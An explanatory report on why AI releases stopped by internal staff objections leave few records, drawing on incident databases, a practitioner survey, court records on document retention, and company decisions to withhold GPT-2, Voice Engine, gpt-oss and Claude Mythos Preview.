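# Why AI deployments stopped by internal objections leave little record

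## What counts as an averted deployment, and why few traces remain

An averted deployment is a planned release of an AI system that an organisation stops, delays or narrows before general release because people inside it object that the system could do harm. The organisation may be a company with a new chatbot or a public agency with software for sorting benefit claims. The objection may come from an engineer, a safety reviewer, an appointed adviser or a board member. These decisions help show whether internal safety work changes what organisations do, but outsiders rarely hear of them. A cancelled system never acquires the users, reviews, complaints and occasional lawsuits that document a released one. It leaves some files on the organisation's servers and the memories of a few staff, many of whom have promised not to talk about it.

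### The four conditions

A case counts as an averted deployment if it meets four conditions. First, release was a realistic prospect, meaning the organisation had a working system or a funded plan and intended to launch it. Second, someone inside objected on grounds of harm. Third, the organisation stopped, delayed or narrowed the release because of that objection. Fourth, it did so before general release, although a pilot may already have been running.

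An averted deployment must have had a realistic prospect of release, so ideas dropped in early discussion don't count. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, a study of why organisations give up on AI projects, use the term non-development for a decision not to build a proposed system. Their term abandonment covers any decision to stop building or using one, for any reason and at any stage. Some averted deployments are abandonments, but a release that was only delayed by six months or limited to adults is not. Many abandonments have nothing to do with harm and happen because the data were poor, the model performed badly, or buying a finished product was cheaper. Bans by regulators and launches defeated by customers or the press are not averted deployments, because the objection came from outside the organisation. Recalls are also excluded because the public already had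 the system.

The third condition is the hard one to establish because it includes a claim about cause. An organisation's stated reason for holding something back, the explanation it gives in public, may not be its deciding reason, the consideration without which it would have decided the other way. Stanford University's language model Alpaca shows how much the two might differ, though it is not an averted deployment because Stanford withdrew it after launch. Critics had complained that Alpaca produced misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. Cost may have been the deciding reason, but the public statement is not enough to establish whether it was.

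Sometimes there is no single deciding reason. One practitioner in Chappidi and Singh's survey had dropped an internal tool for software engineers and selected factors in all six of the survey's categories, from ethics to resources. If harm and cost would each have been enough to stop a project, neither was decisive under the definition, because the other would still have stopped it. If the project would have continued without either one, both were decisive. A researcher who finds a sincere internal warning has therefore met the second condition but still has to establish the third.

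Averted deployments also differ from near misses. An AI incident usually means an event in which an AI system's development or use led to actual harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because someone intervened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD and EU AI Act definitions are based on harm that has happened, while some public databases also include harm that nearly happened. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives an example of a near miss in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights on real streets. In most averted deployments, someone intervenes before there is any such event to record. A pilot that almost injures a patient leaves very different evidence from a meeting that cancels the pilot, though a safety engineer might want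 to call both near misses.

### One feature, from proposal to silence

Suppose a company plans to add a feature to its phone assistant that listens for signs of depression in the user's voice and suggests where to get help. The feature is invented, but real court cases show several ways its records could disappear.

The proposal produces the first records: a product brief, a budget line and a launch date on the planning calendar, all on the product team's shared drive. These are the best proof that release was a realistic prospect, but they are easy to lose by accident. The team overwrites the calendar when plans change, and a person searching the drive five years later won't recognize the project's code name. Chappidi and Singh observe that abandoned projects receive fewer resources and often less formal documentation, so the brief may be the fullest description the feature ever gets.

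Researchers then test the feature. It wrongly flags one healthy teenager in eight and misses many older people who are ill. The research team writes a report and a slide deck and keeps both, along with the raw data. These records could still be deleted or edited. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court found in October 2025 that Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers to "remove" or "block" research on teenagers' mental health to limit the company's liability. That case concerned social media, not AI, and she found only probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on the advice in order to commit misconduct. Meta replied that these were routine legal discussions and that no findings were deleted or destroyed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). The Daily Journal's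 *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that, in a parallel federal case, a magistrate judge let Meta withhold an employee's exchanges with lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered the company to hand over the original deck. Under that ruling, an investigator can see what changed but has to guess why.

A staff clinical psychologist reads the deck and sends the product lead a chat message. She writes that false alarms will frighten teenagers and that a missed case could reassure someone in danger. Her message is the internal objection, and without it the case would be an ordinary product decision. Copies stay in both people's accounts and on the company's server for as long as the retention settings allow. According to the law firm Sidley's account of a federal judge's findings in 2023, Google turned chat history off by default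 and kept one-to-one chats for 24 hours in that setting. With history on, it kept one-to-one chats for 30 days and group conversations for 18 months. Under Google's default, the psychologist's message would be deleted after 24 hours.

Deleting messages quickly can be a housekeeping choice, but judges have suspected companies of doing it to avoid leaving evidence. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail, though he declined to impose sanctions, as the ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* reported. OpenAI (2026), in a court filing against Elon Musk's AI company xAI, alleged that xAI's leaders did business over apps that deleted messages within a week or less, and that more sensitive information was deleted sooner. The claim relies on a sworn statement by a former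 xAI finance chief who now works for OpenAI, so it comes from an interested party. If the claim is accurate, a warning about harm would be among the first messages deleted.

The product lead takes the warning to a launch review attended by the head of research and a company lawyer. Someone circulates a risk memo beforehand and minutes afterwards, and the legal department files them. The lawyer's presence matters because attorney–client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The Department of Justice (2022) accused Google of training its employees to exploit this rule by adding a lawyer, a privilege label and a generic request for advice to sensitive business messages. Courts can reject such claims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge in the copyright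 litigation against OpenAI rejected the company's confidentiality claims for most of a disputed set of Slack messages and emails because they were not legal advice. A judge can review such claims only after somebody sues, however, and a feature that was never released gives few people grounds to sue.

The review drops the feature from the autumn release. The written record of this may be one line in a project tracker, "moved to backlog", which the product team holds and will clear out when it changes software. There may never be a fuller record that gives the reasons. Most of the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's small survey reported no specific process for deciding whether to build or abandon an AI system. The people who attended the review know what happened, but they change jobs, and confidentiality agreements bind many of them.

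The public explanation, if there is one, comes last. A company that never announced the feature can say nothing. If a journalist had already heard about it, a spokesperson might say that the team is concentrating on other priorities, which would be true but would leave out the psychologist. The company could also give a business reason for dropping the feature and keep its lawyers' advice on the subject confidential, by the same logic a court applied in a copyright case over OpenAI's training data. OpenAI's lawyers told the plaintiffs in 2024 that the company had deleted two datasets of pirated books "due to their non-use", then refused to disclose communications with its lawyers about the deletion. Judge Sidney Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, upheld the refusal because the phrase revealed no legal advice, so using it did not waive the privilege.

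### What a cancelled release never produces

All of those records existed for a while, but a larger body of evidence is never created because it depends on release. The voice feature has no users, so no teenager gets a false alarm and no parent complains. Developers usually publish a model's documentation at launch, so the test results stay in the deck. Outside researchers cannot test a system they cannot access, and reporters have nobody to interview.

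Organisations that track AI harm depend heavily on reports from users, affected people, outside researchers and the news media. Sidhu and colleagues describe a detection system in which these sources supply much of the information that automated monitoring of live products does not. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents, and they add that some diffuse harms come to light only when the people affected report them. They also found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

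Older industries have tried to close that gap by requiring people to report problems before anyone gets hurt. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes a nuclear utility that had to notify the US regulator of a problem with its secondary containment, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, even though nothing suggested that a meltdown was coming. In aviation, international rules require investigators to look into near misses under a no-blame principle, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). But these rules apply to equipment in operation, so they would probably miss a design that an engineer talked the manufacturer out of building.

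### Reasons to keep quiet

Some of this silence is defensible. A product plan can be a trade secret. A rival who learns that a company's assistant could detect depression, and how well, benefits from that company's research. Staff also have a claim to privacy, which is hard to protect on a small team because colleagues will know which "clinical reviewer" blocked the launch. Explaining how a system could do harm may also help someone who wants to cause that harm, especially when the objection concerned weapons or hacking.

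These three reasons justify withholding particular details. The company could leave out the accuracy figures, the psychologist's name and the method, and still disclose that it had cancelled a health feature over a risk to teenagers. Trade secrets also lose value as the technology advances, so they are a better reason to delay disclosure than to never disclose.

Candour is the weightier reason, because it covers the discussion itself. People write more bluntly when they do not expect to read their words in a newspaper or a court exhibit. The D.C. Superior Court, in the same order that went against Meta, said that privilege exists to encourage "full and frank communication" with lawyers, and quoted an old remark that half of a decent lawyer's work is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop". Internal review of an AI release also exists to tell people when they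 should stop. If each warning became public, managers might ask for fewer of them, or ask for them by telephone. The 2025 proposal for an AI incident regime has a similar problem. Developers would make safety claims to the government and report events that undermine them, and the proposal concedes that this gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible.

Still, people can speak candidly without a guarantee of permanent secrecy. Aviation's no-blame rule protects people who speak up but also requires an investigation. It is uncertain whether that would work for a decision inside a company, where competitors are watching and there is no wreckage to examine.

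### Maas on forgotten restraint

The problem is older than AI. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, describes it in technologies that people could have pursued but did not, or not for a long time. By his count, states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust". Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb that was never built.

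Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons that exist and arms treaties that failed more readily than technologies that nobody built, which end up as "obscure footnotes". Anyone who estimates the frequency of restraint from the examples that come to mind will therefore guess too low, which is a form of survivorship bias. He warns that his own list may also be an underestimate, because it contains only publicly documented cases and some options have vanished so completely that nobody now realises they were ever open.

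He also claims that when historians come across an unbuilt technology, they tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that its sponsors knew this and would have raced ahead had they seen a chance. A decision that people made out of fear of the consequences then enters the record as a technical failure. AI products are especially open to this misreading because the same evidence often shows both harm and poor performance. The psychologist's reason for stopping the voice feature, one false alarm in eight, is also what an engineer would cite to show that the feature did not work.

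Maas grants that many unbuilt technologies really were unviable, too expensive or redundant, or at least looked so to the people who cancelled them. Political instability or bureaucratic feuds ended others. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". Some of his readings are also open to challenge. He attributes the decline of the early electric car to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring, but the weak batteries of the time would explain much of that decline. Maas later assembled about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment, and said that many needed much further analysis.

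Missing records must lower the count of known cases, but we cannot tell from them how many cases are missing. A researcher who hopes to find restraint may also make the opposite error and see it in every cancelled project. Maas himself attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to both risk and cost. To call that programme a case of restraint, a historian would need evidence that the risk alone could have changed the decision. For a cancelled software feature, the equivalent evidence would probably be a chat message or a page of minutes.

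## What incident databases and practitioner surveys capture

Chappidi and Singh looked for averted deployments in public databases of AI failures and also asked people who build AI systems which projects they had given up. The two methods produced nearly opposite accounts of why organisations stop. A researcher would probably start with the databases, because they are free, searchable and already hold thousands of cases.

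### A search through 2,109 entries

The researchers began with the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced collection of "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies" that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. One column describes how the responsible organisation reacted, and searching it for thirteen words such as "suspension", "scrapped", "cancellation" and "withdrawal" returned 143 entries. The lead researcher read these and the coverage behind them, then removed 52 because the case did not really involve an AI system, or because the organisation had only changed the system or had later brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems, from 2016 to 2025.

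Organisations had already deployed 77 of the 91 systems. At most 14 entries, or 0.7% of the repository, therefore concern systems stopped before deployment. About five of those were stopped as proposals and about five during a pilot.

Even 14 is probably too high, because the count includes objections from anyone. When feedback from other people contributed to an abandonment in this sample, it often came from angry users on social media, civil rights groups or journalists. A project abandoned at the proposal stage may also never have had a realistic chance of release.

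The search could have missed some cases. "Delayed" and "postponed" were not among the thirteen search words, and the researchers excluded systems that survived in a changed form. They left out HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, because it removed facial analysis from its product but kept the product. HireVue's product was already on the market, but the same rule would exclude a company that removed a dangerous feature the week before launch. The rule is sensible for a study of abandonment, but a study of averted deployments that used it would miss every release that was only delayed or narrowed.

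Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, had already used similar evidence to study campaigns against harmful algorithms. They reviewed every incident posted before 2024 in three databases, consulted experts, and ran extra searches for cases outside the United States and Europe. They then chose 40 systems to study closely, including 24 that their owners had abandoned. Each case needed enough public sources to reconstruct what happened, and when several came from the same field, they chose among them partly by how much documentation existed. They would have struggled to build timelines without these criteria, but the cases with the least public documentation were therefore the least likely to be selected.

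Most of the abandonments in "The Fall of an Algorithm" came after deployment. The typical campaign went through six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Outsiders learn that a system exists or does harm, gather evidence, publicise it and argue with the owner, who eventually decides what to do and may shut the system down. Oregon's human services department, for example, had spent four years piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment when it decided to stop, two weeks after an Associated Press story. If any department staff had objected during those four years, a timeline built from public documents might well not show it.

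Johnson and colleagues found that, among the 40 systems, complaints that critics and owners settled in private were much less likely to end in abandonment than complaints that played out in public. This finding doesn't show whether internal objections work, because the sample could not include a system that a private complaint stopped before anyone wrote about it. They also found that relatively few owners explained why they had abandoned a system. The public explanations often mentioned harm, but the researchers suspected that shareholder pressure or poor financial projections had played a part in some cases.

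### Six filters between an event and a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters, all of which an event must pass to enter a public database. The framework concerns harm from systems in use, but it can easily be applied to the hypothetical voice feature that a staff psychologist's warning kept off the market.

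| Filter | What has to happen | The cancelled voice feature |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Harm occurs and someone can detect it | Nobody has the feature, so it harms nobody |
| Attribution | People recognise the harm as an AI failure | There is no harm to attribute |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The company has a test report and some messages, for now |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Staff who know have signed confidentiality agreements |
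| Capture | The database picks up the report | No report exists |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definitions | This depends on the database |

The case doesn't meet the first criterion for inclusion because the databases exist to record harm, and the psychologist prevented it. Its exclusion isn't a flaw in how anyone runs them.

The later filters would still matter if a database dropped the requirement for harm, and they exclude most cases even for products with millions of users. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2024 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations with US users who had sought support. The AI Incident Database, another of the large public collections, had two matching incidents for that year. The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's published rates to every other company's chatbots.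 Even if it were a hundred times too high, the database would hold only two cases out of 24,000.

They try to correct for such gaps by estimating exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, and asking whether harm is growing faster or more slowly than use. This works tolerably well for chatbots, but it can't work for a system that nobody released, because there is no harm or exposure from which to estimate a rate.

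Press coverage does much to determine which incidents enter the databases. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, quote AIAAIC's definition of an incident as an event that "becomes public", so events that stay private are excluded. When they examined the AI Incident Database in 2024, the Guardian was its most common source and four named people had submitted about half of the incidents. Reporting was voluntary and unrewarded. The base of contributors is still narrow. The AI Incident Database credits its lead editor with 3,336 report contributions, more than half of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted. Many contributors send in news articles they happen to come across.

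Companies add little information of their own. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the same database and found only 48 with a tagged public response, such as an acknowledgement by the developer. The editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so the total understates how often companies reply, but even among incidents added since then, only 5.8% had a response. These companies' failures were already in the news, and a company that has quietly cancelled a product has even less reason to write to a database about it.

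### Whether the rules would admit a case

The AI Incident Database accepts cases of credible "near harm" as well as actual harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out five questions for editors. An entry requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials.

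Near harm occurs only when an AI system helps start a chain of events that could readily cause harm, and something independent of the system interrupts that chain. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

The psychologist somewhat resembles the worker at the power switch, in that she is independent of the system and her action prevents the injury, but the worker stopped a machine that was already moving. Similarly, in the guide's other clear example of near harm, a bank employee steps in as the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money. The editors also normally exclude errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use. Their rule for legal documents is the closest match to an averted deployment. A brief containing citations that an AI system invented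 can be an incident if a lawyer files it, but normally isn't if someone catches the citations in a private draft.

Pilots are an exception. Suppose the voice feature had told a healthy teenager in a public trial that she might be depressed, and her parents had complained to a newspaper. The database's editors could record the episode as an incident and list the company's decision to cancel the feature as a response. There would be no entry if the psychologist had persuaded her colleagues before the trial.

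The AI Incident Database has a second category, called "issues", for harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. The editors created it for reports that they had been turning away. The database gives the example of a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China, which did not count as an incident because the harm "has not happened yet". An article about a company that had cancelled a risky product could go into this category, but it would fit poorly. The editors think of issues as "incidents waiting to happen", according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, and a cancelled product no longer poses that risk. The guide also defines a response as an action that someone takes because of an incident, so there is no obvious place to record a decision that prevented one. The entry might describe the hazard without recording that someone removed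 it.

A definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) fits better. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents from hazards, which are events or circumstances in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. Because the definition includes development, it covers unreleased systems. The voice feature would have been a hazard for as long as the company planned to launch it.

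The OECD's incident monitor would be unlikely to include a product cancelled over internal objections. The OECD takes its cases from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, then uses language models to pick out the incidents and hazards. It is developing a process for open submissions, but this would help only if someone who knew about the product was free to submit it. Language models also write the details of each entry from the top three articles about it, so if a cancelled product did get in, the reason given for its cancellation would be whatever the company had told reporters.

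Both collections could therefore include an averted deployment, as an issue in one and a hazard in the other, but only after the case had become public in some other way. The editors of the AI Incident Database invite people to submit doubtful cases, and they accept a first-hand post on social media when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. A former employee's post might be enough, but someone still has to write it. Atherton and McGregor warn that harm inside private organisations may be underrepresented.

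### What 28 practitioners reported

A survey can capture cases that were never publicised. Chappidi and Singh recruited people who commission, build or monitor AI systems through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops, and promised them anonymity. They received 36 complete responses and discarded eight from people who had not worked on AI systems. The other 28 respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned, and 23 projects that they considered justified.

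This method did capture early decisions to stop work. In 11 of the 12 abandoned cases, the respondent said work stopped at a stage other than deployment, compared with 14 of the 91 database cases. Most of these systems would never have made the news. They included a model for identifying fraudulent cryptocurrency users, decision trees for COVID-19 travel warnings, and an in-house language model meant to compete with commercial ones.

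Respondents reported ethical concerns in three of the 12. These three are the only possible cases of averted deployment that the survey found.

The first was a chatbot to help people apply for a public assistance programme. The respondent reported worries about misinformation and about users relying on it too much, but also said that priorities had changed, development would take too long, nobody had defined success, and few people had used the chatbot in a pilot. Work ended at the deployment stage. Asked what might revive the project, the respondent mentioned "better employee bandwidth". If more staff would have been enough to revive it, a staff shortage was probably closer to the deciding reason than misinformation was. This inference rests on a three-word answer, but few other records of abandoned systems include even that much detail.

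The second project aimed to identify high-risk labour operations, apparently on fishing vessels. The respondent listed discrimination, privacy and loss of human agency among the concerns, and said that people consulted about the project had advised against building it. The team also had no way to measure what it wanted to predict and no reliable data to check predictions against. It stopped while it was still turning the problem into one a model could solve, probably before release was a realistic prospect.

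The third was the internal tool for software engineers, whose respondent selected factors in all six categories. The ethical concern was unease about AI that wasn't tied to any particular risk. The project ended even earlier, while the team was still defining the problem.

None of the three clearly meets all four conditions for an averted deployment. The chatbot comes closest, because an organisation had built it and tried it out, but the survey does not establish who raised the concern about misinformation, whether that person objected to the launch, or whether the objection changed anything. The questionnaire asked respondents to tick every factor that applied, a format that captures the range of considerations but is poorly suited to identifying which of them decided the outcome.

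### Why the reasons differ so much

Ethical concerns appear in 81 of the 91 database cases (89%) but only three of the 17 survey cases (18%). The two sources also differ in the other categories, which include "development problems", such as missing data and poor performance, and "organisational dynamics", such as changing priorities and lack of support from leaders.

| Factor | Database cases, from the paper's text (of 91) | Database cases, from the paper's table (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
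|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 | 10 | 9 |

Four of the database counts differ between the paper's text and its summary table, and the text's counts are safer to quote. The text gives 26 cases with development problems, 23 of which involved poor performance, so the table's figure of 23 for development problems may cover only the poor-performance cases. The paper doesn't explain why the count for organisational dynamics is three in one place and ten in the other. The comparison of ethical concerns is unaffected, because the text and the table both give 81.

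Neither 89% nor 18% is a good estimate of how often ethical concerns contribute to abandonment. The database figure is too high because people compile these databases to document harm. Suppose that organisations abandon 1,000 AI projects and that ethical concerns play a part in 100 of them. Reporters hear about 40 of those 100, because the system hurt someone or people protested. They hear about only five of the other 900, because a model that performed too badly to launch is rarely news. A database built from their articles would hold 45 cases, and 89% of them would involve ethical concerns, compared with 10% of all the abandoned projects.

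The odds in the database equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two coverage rates. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and reporters cover the ethical cases 72 times as often as the others, so the odds in the database are 8 to 1. Nobody knows the ratio for real abandoned systems, so nobody can calculate the true share from the 89%.

News coverage also affects which reasons a researcher finds within each case. An article about a biased algorithm will describe the bias even if the owner dropped the algorithm for another reason, and reporters seldom see budgets or disputes between managers. Chappidi and Singh acknowledge that outside accounts may miss organisational and resource factors. Their database count of four cases with resource constraints is therefore probably too low, even for the 91 systems they studied.

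The survey's figure of 18%, or three out of 17 systems, includes five systems that were never abandoned but that respondents thought their organisations should have dropped. None of those five respondents cited an ethical concern, so removing their systems raises the share to 25%, or three out of 12. With so few systems, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 57% even if the 12 were a random sample of abandoned projects.

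The respondents were not a random sample, since they volunteered and chose which projects to describe. Chappidi and Singh found that they were more ready to talk about projects that had continued than ones that had stopped, and suggest that abandoned projects may be less memorable. Several of the 12 systems were tools for colleagues or researchers, such as one that summarised notifications for software engineers. Few people would object to such a tool on ethical grounds. A survey of teams preparing consumer chatbots or medical products might find many more such objections, but these 28 responses cannot be used to estimate how many.

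Some of the gap between the two figures is still probably real. Incident databases contain few failures that stayed inside an organization, and ordinary trouble with data, money and management must end many projects. Anyone who learned about abandoned AI only from databases would overestimate how often ethics plays a part. Neither figure measures how often staff objections stop a launch, because the database figure includes many protests from outside and the survey figure includes projects that were never close to release.

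### Objections that colleagues heard and overruled

The survey briefly describes a few people who objected to projects from within. One respondent was working on software to extract details from lease documents and warned that it would hallucinate, or make things up. The client "favored an AI-integrated solution first", and development continued. Another respondent's team gave up a research project after deciding that a colleague's preferred method was "not scientifically rigorous". The objection about scientific quality succeeded and the one closer to harm failed, but two anecdotes can't establish a pattern.

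The survey's categories make internal objections hard to count. Chappidi and Singh put employees under "stakeholder feedback", together with users, activists, outside experts and the people whose data a system uses. In three of the 12 abandoned projects, stakeholders who were consulted advised against building the system, but the published results do not identify them. An engineer's warning about bias could count as stakeholder feedback, an ethical concern, or both. To find the internal objections, a researcher would have to ask the respondents who raised each concern and with whom.

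Interviews allow that kind of follow-up. Johnson and colleagues recommend speaking directly to the people who decide, and a few researchers have begun to do so. Chappidi and Singh summarise a study in which Kawakami and colleagues interviewed people at US public agencies about how they decide whether to create or adopt AI tools. The study found that pressure from outside organisations was a critical influence, and that there was a disconnect between the concerns of frontline workers and the views of employees with more institutional power. Chappidi and Singh also cite a study of companies by Rakova and colleagues, which found that the incentives of individuals and teams did not match their organisations' mission statements.

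These findings help explain why an internal objection might fail, but they don't show how often objections succeed. They also matter for choosing whom to interview, because where frontline concerns don't reach senior managers, a manager can honestly tell a researcher that nobody objected, while a caseworker remembers objecting and never hearing the outcome.

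## What companies say when they withhold a system

Companies sometimes announce that they are withholding an AI system because it could do harm. These announcements put the decision, its date and the company's stated reason on the public record, so no leak or survey is needed to find them. OpenAI made three such announcements between 2019 and 2025, and Anthropic made one in April 2026. Both companies described the danger in some detail but did not identify anyone inside who had objected to a release.

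### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but published only a much smaller version. The primary record of the decision, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cites "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. The company admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

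OpenAI thanked eleven people by name for comments on drafts, including some of its own staff, but did not report what any of them advised. The doubt it admitted could reflect a real dispute or just a writer's caution.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. When it published its six-month report, it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and it had found no malicious use of the versions already available. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and again reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its research partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

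We can't tell from this outcome whether the delay was necessary. People may have refrained from misusing GPT-2 because the staged release gave others time to prepare, or because a model of that quality was never much use to them.

### Voice Engine, 2024

Voice Engine is an OpenAI model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) that it would "preview but not widely release" the model. It cited the potential for misuse, especially in an election year.

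OpenAI did not say in the announcement that it had recently planned to share the model more widely. Earlier that month the company had told reporters that it would admit up to 100 developers, according to The Japan Times (2024), but it shared the model with only about 10. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had scaled back after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives. By that account the objections came from outside the company, so the case does not meet the definition of an averted deployment. Employees may also have objected, but OpenAI did not mention this in the announcement or through its spokesperson.

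OpenAI's preview of Voice Engine sounded temporary, but the restriction on access lasted. The company had said that it would later make "a more informed decision about whether and how" to deploy the technology at scale. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, June 2024) described the model as "not widely available yet". *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to a similar OpenAI feature called Custom Voices, but only for eligible customers. In October 2026 OpenAI still limited voices copied from recordings to eligible customers, and it required a second recording in which the speaker consents.

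### The open-weight model, 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the developer cannot take it back. "We planned to launch our open-weight model next week," Altman wrote in a post quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. He said the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. Phillips notes in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* that Altman had announced a similar delay the month before.

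OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August and disclosed part of its internal review. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that staff had trained the larger version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this version fell short of "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model able to add significantly to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI did not disclose whether the group had asked for the delay, or whether any member had wanted a longer one.

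A commenter in martinald's *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model* (2025), an online forum thread, suspected another motive. Kimi K2, a strong Chinese open-weight model, had come out the day Altman announced the delay, and the commenter thought OpenAI might need to improve its own model before launching it. Kimi K2's release date also helps to check OpenAI's explanation. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares gpt-oss with Kimi K2, so OpenAI must have made at least some of its safety comparisons after the announcement, although an outside biosecurity group had finished its tests before Kimi K2 appeared. OpenAI therefore did safety work during the delay, but it could have been improving the model at the same time.

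### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it for defensive security work to only about 50 organisations, most of which build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic said it had withheld the model "largely" because of these skills.

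Anthropic adds in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. This is more informative than most public explanations because it rules out a cause that outsiders would otherwise have assumed. Someone at Anthropic chose to withhold the model, but the company's account does not identify that person or report any dissent.

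Anthropic disclosed one internal check, a 24-hour review it held before giving staff wide access to an early version of the model in February. The company worried that the model might damage its internal systems, but the model passed. The review concerned use inside Anthropic, so it is not evidence that anyone objected to a public release.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to release models of the same class with better safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company had "yet to develop" the safeguards this would require. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had considered no existing safeguards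 sufficient less than three months earlier.

The two June statements may be compatible. Anthropic had written that the safeguards needed to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to get in the way of legitimate security work. Fable 5 came with "conservative safeguards", according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), and a filter that blocks too much is easier to build than a precise one. Anthropic also kept a less restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, for selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!*. But the company could also have lowered its standard to sell the model, and its public statements are consistent with either explanation.

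### Why a launch date makes a delay visible

OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model was easy to see because the press had reported that a launch was expected the following week, and Altman confirmed it. The OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), lists the unreleased model as a hazard and includes Altman's explanation.

Voice Engine seems to have been delayed for about as long as OpenAI's open-weight model, which came out about three weeks after the week OpenAI had planned. A draft announcement gave a Voice Engine launch date of 7 March 2024, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*, which repeats reporting by the technology site TechCrunch and is a weak source on its own. OpenAI announced the limited preview on 29 March, 22 days later. The open-weight model's delay made international news within a day,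 but the planned Voice Engine date became public only about a year later because OpenAI had never announced it.

A public launch date also helps show that release was a realistic prospect, which is the first condition for an averted deployment. Anthropic had set no public date for Mythos Preview, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever intended a general release. But a missed date doesn't show why a release was delayed, as with the adult mode that OpenAI promised for ChatGPT. Companies can avoid publicly missing a date by not announcing one for products that they expect their own reviewers to question.

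### A scheme for coding explanations

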